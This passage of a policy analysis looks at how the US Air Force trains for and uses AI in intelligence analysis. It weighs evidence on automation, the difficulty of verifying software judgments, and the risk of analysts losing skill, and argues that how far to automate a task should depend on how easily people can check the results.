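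Evidence on which training works best is thinner. Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* describes an August 2026 RAND report that urged the service to treat AI skills as part of readiness for war. The report proposed short certificates for officers and warrant officers to accumulate during their careers. It found few assessments of such certificates in military or government organisations, and recommended pilot programmes before wider use. Menthe and colleagues had made training a condition of success more than five years earlier.

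Use in combat has moved well beyond isolated trials. CSET cites media reports that the Maven Smart System, software that supports military decisions, was key to sustained, rapid targeting in the US military's Operation Epic Fury. This is much stronger evidence that such tools are mature than a single cell's output in 2021. But the pace of targeting does not show how often the underlying intelligence was right or how much of the work analysts still did themselves.

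### How much of the analysis to automate

Someone could accept this evidence and still think that Menthe and colleagues expected too little of the technology. Skiadas (2025), in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, argues that intelligence failures have often come less from missing information than from poor synthesis of existing data. If so, software that performs the synthesis might reduce the errors people make after reading, whereas a filter that only chooses what they read would not.

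More capable systems also weaken the filtering model's main assumption, that reading time is scarce. If software can read all 10,000 items and draft an assessment, it doesn't need to select the 500 that an analyst has time to read. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have described a future in which analysts and autonomous AI agents work together and transform how analysis is done.

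In 2016, Alkire and colleagues thought software was highly unlikely to take over all-source analysis, which combines every available kind of intelligence to judge intentions and make predictions. They believed this work required years of experience, and cited a RAND estimate that fully automated prediction of an event such as a terrorist attack would not arrive before 2030, if ever. These forecasts predate large language models, so they are weak evidence about what software can do now.

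The stronger objections to automation apply even if the software performs well. One is that software that writes assessments is hard to verify. Ish and colleagues found no general measure of benefit for automated analysis, the category it belongs to. An agency could require the software to match human performance, but equal error rates can hide different errors. People might miss vehicles in poor light, for example, while software misses them in crowded scenes. And if software checks every report where people used to check a sample, the same rate of false alarms produces many more of them, and staff need more time to correct them.

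Another reply is that analysts who let software do their thinking will gradually lose rigour, however good the algorithms become. An article published by Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, makes this argument and cites early research suggesting that heavy reliance on such tools can impede critical thinking. It also accepts that governments cannot ignore the tools, because other countries will use them. The argument about skill depends heavily on the problem of verification, because loss of skill would matter less if nobody needed to check the software.

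The Air Force should therefore decide how far to automate a task largely by how easily people can check the result. An analyst can compare a translation with the original or a vehicle count with the image, so software can do most of this work while people inspect a sample. But analysts may not know for months whether a judgment about an opposing commander's intentions was right. Software may still produce a better judgment than a tired analyst would, but the Air Force would struggle to know that in time and would need people who can still do the analysis themselves to challenge the result.
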